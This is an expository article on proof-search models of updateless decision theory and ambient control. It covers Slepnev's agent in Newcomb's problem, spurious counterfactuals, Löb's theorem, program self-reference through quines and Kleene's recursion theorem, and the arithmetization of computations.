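# Proof-search formalizations of updateless decision theory and ambient control

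## Background: decisions made by programs, and what proofs can show

Proof-search formalizations of updateless decision theory are mathematical models of an agent that chooses by proving theorems. The agent is a computer program that can read its own source code and the source code of its world. It looks for proofs of sentences such as "if this program returns action 1, the world yields 1,000,000", and returns the action with the best outcome it has proved. The yield is a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The models are meant to define precisely what makes one action better than another when the agent is deterministic and only one of the actions will ever occur. Nobody proposes to run such agents on real problems, because the search would take far too long.

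Most of the work appeared between 2010 and 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Wei Dai's founding post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name "updateless" came later. In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, published *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which introduced the first of the agents treated here. Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalization. The underlying idea was Vladimir Nesov's "ambient control", which built on Dai's theory. Dai had built on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Slepnev published *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on joint work with Nesov, in December 2011, and several posts in 2012 worked out variants. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied some of the same logic to games between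 programs. Benja Fallenstein wrote a tutorial on a related approach, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, in February 2015.

### What "could" means for a program

Slepnev's 2010 post sets up the problem with two programs. The agent program A() takes no input and returns an integer that encodes an action. The world program U(), which the post calls world(), also takes no input. It calls A() and returns the utility actually obtained. A() has access to the source code of both programs. Neither program involves randomness or hidden information, so the code of A() determines its output, just as the definition of pi determines its millionth digit.

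Suppose A() returns 1. Then "A() returns 2" is a false statement about a fixed computation, like 7 × 8 = 54. But to choose, the agent seems to need to consider what would happen if it returned 2. Ordinary decision theory avoids this difficulty because it starts with a table of each available action's outcome. An agent that has only two pieces of source code must work out this table itself.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

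The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take the second box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. Let action 1 be taking one box (the second) and action 2 taking both. With the predictor as a line of code, the world program is:

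```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The first call to A() is the prediction and the second is the choice. If A() returns 1, the second box holds 1,000,000 and U() returns 1,000,000. If A() returns 2, the second box holds 0 and U() returns 1,000.

Many philosophers think the player should take both boxes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends that answer even when the boxes are transparent, because taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He grants that nearly all one-boxers get a million and most two-boxers get a thousand, but does not think this shows that two-boxers are irrational. In the program, getting the extra thousand would require the first call to return 1 and the second to return 2, for a total of 1,001,000, but a deterministic A() without input returns the same value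 on both calls. A two-boxer may accept the program as a description of the case and still insist that the player's decision affects only the second call. The proof-search agents cannot represent that view, since any sentence about A() applies to both calls.

A reader of the 2010 post asked why the agent should prove anything when one could replace every call to A() in the world program with a constant, run the result once for each constant, and pick the best. Slepnev conceded that proofs add little for worlds like this one. They help when the world contains a second program, written differently, that provably returns the same value as A(), because replacing the calls to A() would leave that program unchanged. Slepnev's main purpose, however, was to show that perfect self-knowledge need not stop an agent from considering actions it will not take.

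### Dai's theory and its missing part

The framework came from Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An agent knows its own source code, has received an input string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. Dai asks what follows from this code, on input X, returning Y. Any program that calls the code on X will get Y back. So will any program that calls a different but logically equivalent subroutine, which means that a choice has consequences beyond the places where the agent's own code runs. The physical universe enters as one more program with the agent inside it. The agent comes with a list of world programs P1, P2, P3, … that it cares about, and with a utility function over their execution histories E1, E2, E3, …. For each candidate output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over those histories, and it returns the Y that maximizes

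Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) · utility(E1, E2, E3, …).

The later name refers to a step the procedure leaves out. When the agent receives X, it does not set to zero the probability of the world programs in which X never occurs. These programs still count in the comparison if the agent's output makes a difference to them, and drop out anyway if it doesn't.

All the difficulty is in P_Y, because the agent has to judge how some computations will turn out if another computation has a certain result. Dai had no method for this. The post assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the beliefs, and it lists reasoning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows) as an open problem. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) condenses the theory into a few formulas, in which the subroutine becomes a function M inside the expected-utility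 sum. Proof search was an attempt to replace the subroutine with something definite. It drops the probabilities, and the agent counts only the consequences it can prove.

### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system S consists of axioms and rules of inference, both exact enough for a machine to apply. A proof in S is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm can decide whether any given sequence is a proof. A program can therefore search for proofs by running through all strings of symbols in order of length and keeping those that pass this check.

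Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the natural numbers. Its vocabulary is 0, a successor operation s ("plus one"), addition and multiplication. Two of the axioms, in the form that the lecture notes *Predicate logic* give them, are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). Let 1 abbreviate s(0) and 2 abbreviate s(s(0)). Then 1 + 1 = 2 has a short proof:

- s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), by the second axiom;
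- s(s(0) + 0) = s(s(0)), by the first.

PA also contains induction: if 0 has a property, and s(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property that can be expressed in the language, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

Numbers can encode program texts and the stages of a computation, so "A() returns 1" can be written as a long but ordinary statement of arithmetic. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* proves that even systems much weaker than PA can represent every computable function. It follows that if A() is an ordinary program that returns 1, PA proves A() = 1, if only by a tedious proof that traces the run step by step, and therefore also proves A() ≠ 2. This matters a great deal for these agents because a long enough proof search will find both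 proofs.

### Implications with false premises

In these systems, "P implies Q", written P → Q, is a material implication, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. For example, "If 7 is even, then 7 = 1,000" is true because 7 is odd. More generally, ¬P → (P → Q) holds for any Q. *A Note about Theories* leaves the proof to the reader. If we assume both ¬P and P, we have a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Q.

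In Newcomb's problem with an agent that returns 1, the sentence "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" is true, but so are "A() = 2 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 50,000,000". Only the first reflects how the world program works; the others hold only because A() does not return 2. In the 2011 post, Slepnev calls such statements "silly" counterfactuals and gives the example that a different action would have made Santa appear. He points out that in a computable universe they are provable as well as true. Researchers call a proof of this kind spurious when an agent acts on it.

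The same fact makes penalizing false beliefs an unreliable way to judge candidates for Dai's intuition module. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post gave a counterexample in which U() is 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise. The module is 99 percent sure both that A() = 1 implies U() = 1 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 5. The agent compares 1 with 5, returns 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are then true, the first because its premise is false, yet they led the agent to the worse action. Requiring proofs instead of true beliefs rules out some candidates, but it does not by itself exclude implications that are true only because their premises are false.

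### Consistency and soundness

A system S is consistent if there is no sentence P such that S proves both P and ¬P. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, since anything follows from a contradiction. S is sound if all its theorems about the natural numbers are true. A sound system is always consistent, because P and ¬P cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system with the usual rules of logic and 1 + 1 = 3 as its only axiom about numbers is consistent, because nothing else in it constrains what "+" or "3" stands for, but it is unsound because the axiom is false.

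Unsoundness is easy to mistake for inconsistency. In the 2011 post, Slepnev considered a system that proves A() ≠ 1 about an agent that then returns 1, and at first wrote that this would make the system inconsistent. After a reader objected, Slepnev changed the word to "unsound". The argument had shown only that the system proved a false statement. To be inconsistent, the system would also have to prove A() = 1.

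### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Numbers can encode proofs just as they encode programs, so arithmetic can express facts about provability. Write S ⊢ P for "there is a proof of P in S", and □P for the arithmetical sentence that expresses the same thing inside the language of S. Let ⊥ be some fixed absurdity, such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses that S is consistent. For PA and the stronger systems that matter here, □ obeys three rules:

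1. If S ⊢ P, then S ⊢ □P.
2. S ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. S ⊢ □P → □□P.

The first rule holds because S can verify any particular proof, and the second holds because joining two proofs end to end gives another proof. The third is the first rule formalized inside S, and a full derivation takes about a dozen pages.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. In symbols, if S is consistent, then S ⊬ ¬□⊥.

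The proof uses a sentence G that is provably equivalent to its own unprovability, S ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Gödel showed how to construct such self-referential sentences for any property that arithmetic can express. If S proved G, it would prove □G by rule 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, G has no proof. S is strong enough to formalize this argument, which gives S ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If S also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which a consistent S cannot do.

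The theorem also yields a more serious example of a consistent but unsound system: PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent even though the axiom is false.

### Löb's theorem

Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true. One might expect PA to prove as much, at least one sentence at a time, by proving □P → P for each P. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what becomes of a sentence equivalent to its own provability, and Martin Löb's answer three years later settled the wider matter too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves □P → P only in the trivial case where it already proves P. In symbols:

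if S ⊢ □P → P, then S ⊢ P.

For the proof, construct a sentence L such that S ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P), and assume S ⊢ □P → P.

1. From L → (□L → P), rules 1 and 2 give S ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P).
2. Rule 3 gives S ⊢ □L → □□L, so S ⊢ □L → □P.
3. With the assumption, S ⊢ □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So S ⊢ L, and by rule 1, S ⊢ □L.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give S ⊢ P.

Schwarz's textbook compares Löb's argument to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that he does. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable", and with that change it is valid. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is ⊥. If a system proves ¬□⊥, it also proves □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥.

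By Löb's theorem, if S proves □P → P, then S also proves P. It does not follow that S proves the implication (□P → P) → P. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) presents this confusion as a puzzle. The implication would imply ¬□P → P, making every unprovable sentence true, including 2 = 1. The error is in line 4. Rule 1 applies only to theorems of S, and if □P → P is only assumed, L is not yet a theorem, so □L does not follow.

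Barasz and colleagues give an example of how Löb's theorem affects programs that act on proofs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program named FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation looks stable, but so does mutual defection, with no proof in PA that either copy will cooperate. If P is the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", then PA proves □P → P, because FairBot's code makes it cooperate with its copy if PA proves P. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, so the two copies cooperate. Slepnev was the first to prove this.

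## An agent that acts on the best outcome it can prove

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev fills the gap that Dai left with a search through proofs. The agent looks for theorems of the form A() = a → U() = u, for any action a and any utility u. Nesov's name for such a theorem is a "moral argument", because proving it can justify an action. The search covers every proof up to a fixed length, the proof bound N. When it ends, the agent returns the action that goes with the highest utility it found:

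```
def A():
    best_a, best_u = 0, -infinity
    for p in all strings of at most N symbols:
        if p is a proof in S of "A() = a → U() = u" for some a, u:
            if u > best_u:
                best_a, best_u = a, u
    return best_a
```

The sentence in quotation marks mentions A(), so the program must contain a description of its own code, which a standard construction makes possible. The sentence also mentions U(), whose code calls A(). One reader worried that two copies of the agent in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore call each other forever. Slepnev replied that the agent never runs U() or itself. It only checks a finite number of strings, so it always halts. But this would take extremely long, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100.

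If the search finds no moral argument, this version returns 0. Slepnev had not specified what to do in this case, and when the same reader raised it, he suggested returning either a random action or zero.

Because the search always runs to the end, the order of the proofs matters only for ties. By contrast, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that acts on whatever proofs about its actions it finds first, so its choice depends on the search order.

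### The search in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the proof for taking one box follows the world program line by line:

1. Assume A() = 1.
2. The condition on box2 holds, so box2 = 1,000,000.
3. The condition in the last line holds, so U() = box2 = 1,000,000.
4. Therefore A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000.

The proof for taking both boxes is just as short:

1. Assume A() = 2.
2. Since 2 ≠ 1, box2 = 0.
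3. For the same reason the last line returns box1 + box2, so U() = 1,000.
4. Therefore A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

Neither proof looks inside A(). They are the intended proofs, which get from an action to its outcome through the world program alone.

Suppose the search reaches the second proof first. It sets best_a to 2 and best_u to 1,000. When it reaches the other proof, it replaces these with 1 and 1,000,000. It then checks the remaining strings, many of which prove the same two theorems with useless extra steps. At the end it returns 1, unless one of those strings proves a utility above 1,000,000.

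It is not obvious that the agent will avoid misleading proofs. If A() returns 1, S also proves A() = 2 → U() = 50,000,000, and an agent that found this proof would return 2.

### Why the agent gets the million

Let u* be the highest utility the search finds, and a* the corresponding action. The agent returns a*, so the premise A() = a* is true. If S is sound, the theorem A() = a* → U() = u* is also true, so U() = u*. The agent always gets the utility stated in its chosen theorem because acting on the theorem makes the premise true. Slepnev called this reason "very weird" and advised people to read it more than once.

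In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds the intended proof for one box, so u* is at least 1,000,000. By the argument just given, U() = u*. The world program never returns more than 1,000,000, and it returns that much only when A() = 1, so the agent takes one box.

The same reasoning applies to every world where the utility depends only on which action A() returns. If the search finds the intended proof for the best action, u* is at least as high as the best available utility, and it cannot be higher because the agent actually receives u*. One commenter on the post doubted that anyone could build a world where the algorithm intuitively fails to optimize, except by making the proofs too long. The commenter was right about worlds of this kind, but Slepnev conceded that other worlds are hopeless. A world program that inspects the agent's source code or counts its steps could single out this program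 and penalize it.

The argument assumes that S is sound, but for this agent consistency is enough. Both programs halt, so S can prove the true values of A() and U() by tracing their runs. If the chosen theorem gave a false value for U(), S would prove two different values for U(), which a consistent S cannot do. An inconsistent S proves every moral argument, so the agent would return whichever action happened to be paired with the largest number it could write within N symbols.

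The argument also assumes that the intended proof for the best action fits within N. A world program might need a long computation to produce the better outcome but only a short one to produce the worse. The agent would then find only the proof for the worse action, take that action, and receive the low utility it had proved.

A commenter suggested a way around this. The agent would prove sentences of the form "X and A() = a together imply U() = u", where X is an unproved assumption that shortens the proof. It would then add up the utilities for each action, giving less weight to those with a longer X. Slepnev objected that X can be "false", which is very short and makes every utility provable for every action.

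### Why each action appears to have one outcome

In Newcomb's problem, the agent proves that if it takes one box it gets 1,000,000, and that if it takes two it gets 1,000. It then takes one box, so the premise of the second theorem is false. Slepnev argued that the agent nevertheless cannot derive a contradiction from that premise, and a commenter worked through the steps.

Suppose the search found both A() = b → U() = u and A() = b → U() = v, with u and v different. If the agent returned b, U() would have two different values, which is impossible. So the agent does not return b.

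1. Under the assumption A() = b, S proves both U() = u and U() = v, and hence u = v.
2. S also proves u ≠ v. So it proves A() ≠ b.
3. From A() ≠ b, S proves A() = b → U() = w for any w whatsoever.
4. Take a w higher than the utility the agent actually gets. The search finds this theorem too, so u* is at least w.
5. But u* is the utility the agent actually gets, which is a contradiction.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, a proof that two-boxing yields 42, together with the proof that it yields 1,000, would show that A() ≠ 2. From this, the agent could prove that two-boxing yields 2,000,000. If it took both boxes because of that proof, S would have proved a false statement.

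*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) discusses this result under the heading "Consequences appear consistent". A one-boxing agent proves A() = 2 → U() = 1,000, although U() = 1,000 contradicts the facts about both programs. None of the proofs it finds exposes the contradiction, so the option it doesn't take looks like a possible world.

In February 2012 a reader, gRR, asked Nesov what was wrong with deriving a contradiction from A() = 2, since mathematicians routinely refute assumptions that way. Nesov agreed that it would show A() = 2 to be false, but it would also make A() = 2 → U() = u provable for every u, "which breaks our algorithm". By then he had a further rule that prevents such refutations. The halting-oracle agent uses this rule, while the 2010 agent relies instead on its search for the highest utility.

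Step 4 of the proof needs two assumptions that the argument for the million did not. One is that N is large enough to fit the combined proof, which contains both original proofs and a few extra lines. If each original proof is longer than N/2, the agent may find both and never reach the refutation. Its choice is no worse, but its table then lists two outcomes for one action.

The other assumption is that the search considers some utility higher than the one the agent gets. Suppose it considered only 1,000 and 1,000,000, and settled ties in favor of action 1. S could then prove A() = 1 fairly easily, by verifying the one-boxing proof inside S and adding that no permitted utility exceeds 1,000,000. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bound for similar programs in which the work of verifying a proof grows only polynomially with the proof's length.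 With a large enough N, the agent would find this proof of its own action, then derive A() ≠ 2, and from that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000. It would still return 1 because of the tie rule, but it would have proved both that two-boxing yields 1,000 and that it yields 1,000,000.

### What the agent cannot prove about itself

The agent has its own source code, and the arguments above are ordinary mathematics. A reader of Slepnev's post wondered why the agent could not follow them too, prove A() ≠ 2, and produce the contradiction after all. The same reader then found the answer. After proving that one box yields 1,000,000 and two boxes yield 1,000, the agent must also show that no other proof within the bound establishes a higher payoff before it can conclude that it will take one box. The argument that no such proof exists assumes that S is consistent.

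S can formalize this argument, with the assumption left in:

S ⊢ ¬□⊥ → A() = 1.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S does not prove ¬□⊥, so the agent cannot remove the condition that S is consistent. Someone outside the agent can remove it by using a stronger system. For an agent that searches in PA, adding the axiom that PA is consistent to PA gives a short proof of what the agent will do. Will Sawin, commenting on Nesov's post, noted that an external agent "with more understanding" could prove which action the agent takes. Giving the agent the stronger system would not help, because it would then need to prove that system's consistency.

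Strictly speaking, the agent needs less than consistency. It only has to rule out certain proofs of at most N symbols, and the proof of A() = 1 that traces the run step by step does so. But that proof records the whole search, so it is far longer than N. Nesov's follow-up post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, therefore separates what is provable in a theory from what is provable by the agent, which has to stop searching and act. The agent's actual action is provable in the theory but not by the agent.

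Sawin gave a general reason why there could not be a cleverer, shorter proof. Suppose the agent proved that it takes action 1, with enough of the bound left to extend the proof a little. It would have refuted action 2, so it could prove that action 2 yields an enormous utility, and it would not take action 1. Since a sound S cannot prove a false statement about the agent's action, no such proof exists. Sawin made an exception for proofs too close to the maximum length to be extended. Nesov states the same condition as the agent "isn't out of time". In the comments on the follow-up, he conceded that he had not formalized this condition. He listed it as an open problem.

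The follow-up post shows that the agent cannot prove its actual utility either, at least when another action has a different provable outcome. Suppose the agent proved both U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Taking both boxes (action 2) would then imply two different utilities, so the agent could prove that it does not take both boxes. From that, it could again prove any utility for taking both boxes.

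This limitation also affects other programs that reason about the agent in S. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post hoped to use Löb's theorem to show that two such agents would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs. If each could prove that the other cooperates exactly when it does, each would prove something like "if I cooperate, I get 5" and "if I defect, I get 2", and cooperate. Slepnev objected that the step from these proofs to cooperation is true, but that this argument doesn't prove it in S. S can't rule out that an agent also finds a proof of "if I defect, I get 42", and defects. To rule this out, the agents would have to assume that their own proof checker is consistent. He concluded that the approach seemed to fail when payoffs are unequal. He also doubted that any one utility-maximizing algorithm would solve such games in general, since it would also provide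 a unique solution to every bargaining problem.

### Adding "the agent maximizes" as an axiom

According to Nesov, the agent needs no axiom saying that it chooses the better action, because its code simply makes that choice. He was answering Nisan, a reader of *Controlling Constant Programs*, who thought the agent already had such an axiom and used it to deduce A() = 1 from its two moral arguments. Sawin added that this deduction would lead to a contradiction.

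A commenter on Slepnev's post had written out a full set of axioms of this kind. Let A and U be constants for the action and the utility, with the actions numbered as before:

- **Options:** A = 1 or A = 2.
- **World:** either A = 1 and U = 1,000,000, or A = 2 and U = 1,000.
- **Maximization:** for all a, b, u and v, if A = a → U = u, and A = b → U = v, and u > v, then A ≠ b.

The derivation begins well. The world axiom gives A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. By maximization, A ≠ 2, so A = 1. The commenter thought this form made it clear that no contradiction could arise.

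Nesov derived a contradiction by continuing the proof for two more lines. Since A ≠ 2, the implication A = 2 → U = 1,000,000,000 holds. Its value of U is higher than the one in A = 1 → U = 1,000,000, so maximization gives A ≠ 1. The axioms now prove both A = 1 and A ≠ 1, and therefore every statement.

The inconsistency comes from the maximization axiom, not the world axiom. In any world with two actions, if A = 1, then A = 2 is false, so A = 2 → U = w is true for every w, including values higher than the actual utility. The maximization axiom then implies A ≠ 1. If A = 2, the same reasoning gives A ≠ 2.

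The program avoids this because it compares only the implications it has proved within N, while the axiom compares all true implications. In a correct version of the axiom, if the agent finds a proof of A = a → U = u and finds no proof of an equal or better outcome for b, then A ≠ b. S already proves this version, since it only describes the code. But to apply it, the agent must show that it finds no such proof for b, which brings back the problem of consistency.

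The commenter asked why an agent should not know that it is a utility maximizer. Nesov replied that it can know this, but cannot use the fact to work out how the outcome depends on its decision. While the agent is working that out, "the decision itself should remain unknown". Nesov held that the rules that turn arguments into actions belong in the program, outside the theory in which the agent looks for the arguments. Nesov also objected that the world axiom gives the agent the connection between action and utility, when finding that connection in the two definitions is most of the work of deciding. The commenter defended the axiom as a stored result of earlier reasoning.

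Two attempts at repair followed. In the first, the maximization axiom would restrict a separate constant, FinalA, which stands for the real decision. The commenter immediately noticed that if FinalA is what the agent really does, the world should depend on FinalA and not on A. The second attempt introduced a variable X for all possible agents. Any X that decides on 1 receives 1,000,000, any X that decides on 2 receives 1,000, and the actual decision is whatever the best X decides. One can then prove that the decision is 1, with no apparent contradiction. Some of the possible agents really do take both boxes, so the implications about them do not have false premises. But this approach requires a function that gives the reward of every possible agent, and the program U() does not provide one because it takes no input and returns a single number.

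### What the agent "could" do

Slepnev described the result as "a workable concept of 'could'" for a deterministic program. The agent could take an action in the sense that it proves an outcome for that action, compares the outcome with the others, and would return the action if its outcome were the highest. This works even though the agent has perfect access to its own code, because no proof within the bound shows that the other actions are impossible. The argument for the million does not settle whether the theorem about a rejected action expresses a fact about what would have happened.

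A reader called torekp saw no mystery to solve, arguing that ordinary counterfactuals follow from physical laws. By the ideal gas law, for example, doubling the temperature of a gas at constant volume would double its pressure. On this view, a deterministic agent could take any action that only its own rationality prevents. Another commenter explained why this approach gives a different decision theory from Slepnev's. It evaluates an alternative choice by replacing the agent in the present state of the world with a version that makes that choice, and then letting physics run on. If the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a physical copy of itself, the replacement doesn't change the copy, so defecting gives the agent a better result whatever the copy does. Slepnev's agent works out what follows if a certain program returns a certain value, and that assumption covers the copy too. Torekp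 still wanted to keep physical counterfactuals and add logical ones to them, arguing that people have no access to their source code and still need to know the physical results of their actions.

The post doesn't explain "could" for anything else. When a reader asked whether "our universe could have a green sky" still meant something, Slepnev said only that someone might find another way to handle such statements. He warned that the method would "fail miserably" for other agents.

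*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example of the failure, using a related search for the best provable outcome. A program has three options, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its only instruction is to return Low. PA easily proves that the program does not return Med. PA therefore also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3", and the search may name Med as the program's best option. When an agent examines its own actions, a proof that it does not take an action would lead it to take that action, making the proof's conclusion false. This program returns Low whatever the search finds, so the conclusion that it does not return Med remains true. The example leads Soares and Fallenstein to ask how complex a decision algorithm must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is one.

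## How the agent refers to its own source code

The proof-search agent looks for sentences about A(), which is the agent itself. To write such a sentence down, the program needs its own text. A programmer can't supply it by pasting the program's text into the program in quotation marks, because that makes the program longer and the quotation no longer matches it. Pasting in the longer text makes the program longer again.

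Slepnev's 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice* poses the question of what a program returns if it searches for a proof that it returns 1, returns 1 if it finds one, and returns 0 otherwise. Like the agent, this program only checks strings and never runs itself, so only the regress of quotations needs a solution. A commenter on the post mistakenly saw a different regress, arguing that the program must first determine whether it will return 1, which requires determining whether it will return 1, and so on until it gives up.

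### A template with a gap

A program can hold a quotation of its own text with one piece missing, and then compute the missing piece. These three lines of Python do so:

```
t = 't = %r\nsource = t %% t\nprint(source)'
source = t % t
print(source)
```

Inside the quotation, `%r` marks the gap, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The quotation doesn't have to contain itself, because it has a gap where its own text would go. The program's second line fills the gap in the template `t` with `t` itself, in quotation marks. The template starts with `t = ` and the gap, so filling the gap produces the program's first line, and the rest of the template produces the other two. `source` then holds the complete program, which the third line prints.

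The agent also needs the text of the world program. A complete definition of U() includes the definition of A(), as Slepnev points out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent can therefore store U() with its calls to A() left in, and add its own text:

```
w = 'def U(): ...'
t = 'w = %r\nt = %r\nagent = t %% (w, t)\n...'
agent = t % (w, t)
world = agent + '\n' + w

def sentence(a, u):
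    return claim(agent, 'A()', a) + ' → ' + claim(world, 'U()', u)

def A():
    best_a, best_u = 0, -infinity
    for p in strings(N):
        for a in actions:
            for u in utilities:
                if is_proof(p, sentence(a, u)) and u > best_u:
                    best_a, best_u = a, u
    return best_a
```

The dots in t stand for the remaining lines, including the helper functions omitted here. One of these, `claim`, takes a program text, a call and a value, and produces the arithmetical formula expressing that the call returns the value. In Newcomb's problem, `sentence(1, 1000000)` is A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 with both programs written out in full.

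### Quines, Kleene's theorem and the diagonal lemma

Programmers call the three-line program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because it prints its own text. The agent builds its own text in the same way but passes it to `sentence` instead of printing it.

The general result behind both is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it as follows. Let f be any computable function that turns each program text into another program text. Then there is a program e such that

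φ_e ≃ φ_f(e),

where φ_e is the function that e computes, and ≃ means that both programs give the same output on every input. If f(x) is the program that prints x, then e is a quine.

*Resource Bounded Unprovability of Computational Lower Bounds* uses a second form of the theorem, which is more convenient for building agents. In this form, for every program t with two inputs, there is a program k such that k(w) = t(k, w) for every w. A programmer can write t as if its first input will be the text of the finished program, and the theorem provides a k that works without being given its own text. The notation s(x, y) denotes the text of program x with its first input fixed as y.

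1. Let m be the program that, on inputs x and w, computes s(x, x) and then runs t on s(x, x) and w.
2. Let k be s(m, m).
3. Then k(w) = m(m, w) = t(s(m, m), w) = t(k, w).

Here m is the template and its first input is the gap. The step from m to s(m, m) fills the gap with the template's own text.

The diagonal lemma does the same for sentences. For every formula ψ(y) with one free variable there is a sentence φ such that

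S ⊢ φ ↔ ψ(⌜φ⌝),

where ⌜φ⌝ is the number that encodes φ. Gödel's sentence G comes from taking "y has no proof in S" as ψ(y). O'Connor (2019), in *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?*, gives a short proof. Let θ(x) be the formula "filling the gap in formula number x with the number x yields a sentence that has the property ψ", and let φ be θ(⌜θ⌝). Then φ states that filling the gap in θ with θ's own number yields a sentence with the property ψ. But the sentence this yields is φ.

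*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives the recursion theorem and logical self-reference from a single scheme, but the results differ. A quine only outputs its own text, while Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program that can perform any computation on its own text. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence, which computes nothing, and a theorem of S that the sentence is equivalent to a statement about its own number.

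The proof-search agent needs only Kleene's recursion theorem to refer to its own source code. Its sentences A() = a → U() = u are about a program and don't refer to themselves. The diagonal lemma is used when someone reasons about the agent with Gödel's or Löb's theorem. It is also the natural tool for defining an agent as a formula of arithmetic instead of a program.

### From programs to formulas

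The function `claim` has to express a computation in a language that has little more than addition and multiplication. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, treats the incompleteness theorems as results about computation first and arithmetic second. O'Connor shows how the translation works, starting with a way to pack two numbers into one. The number p encodes the pair x, y if

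2p = (x + y + 1)(x + y) + 2y.

For example, 18 encodes the pair 2, 3 and no other. Pairs of pairs can then encode formulas and program texts.

A computation is a sequence of stages whose length one may not know in advance, so it needs a different device, Gödel's β function:

β(x, y, i) = x mod (1 + (i + 1)y).

With y = 2, the divisors for i = 0, 1 and 2 are 3, 5 and 7. Dividing 56 by them gives remainders of 2, 1 and 0, so x = 56 and y = 2 together encode the sequence 2, 1, 0. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that some x and y encode every finite sequence in this way.

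The sequence 2, 1, 0 could be the trace of a program that starts at 2, subtracts 1 repeatedly, and stops at 0. The statement that this program stops becomes "there are numbers x, y and n such that β(x, y, 0) = 2, β(x, y, i) = β(x, y, i + 1) + 1 for every i below n, and β(x, y, n) = 0". For A(), each number in the sequence encodes the whole state of the machine, and the condition linking neighboring numbers encodes the rules of the programming language. The resulting formula, α(v), means that some trace of A() ends with the output v.

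This formula represents A() in S. If A() returns n, then S proves α(n), and it proves ¬α(m) for every other number m. Even Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, is strong enough for this.

One can now extend S by definition, adding a constant symbol A with the axiom α(A) and a constant symbol U with the corresponding axiom for the world program. S proves that exactly one number satisfies each formula, so the new symbols add no theorems in the old vocabulary. They only let the agent write A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 instead of spelling out two programs. The definitions need not come from programs, and ambient control makes use of this.

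The constant A names the actual action, but the agent cannot return "A". The sentence A = A → U = U is a theorem but gives no guidance. The agent therefore needs a list of expressions that it can act on directly, such as the numerals 1 and 2, and it accepts a theorem as a moral argument only if its antecedent equates A with one of these. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* instead uses constants to name the available moves. Its formal system has one constant for cooperating and one for defecting, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length.

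### What is true, what S proves and what the agent proves

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with PA as its system S, and returns 1. Four sentences about the case then fare differently:

| Sentence | True | Provable in S | Provable by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| A() = 1 | yes | yes | no |
| A() = 2 → U() = 50,000,000 | yes | yes | no |
| S is consistent | yes | no | no |

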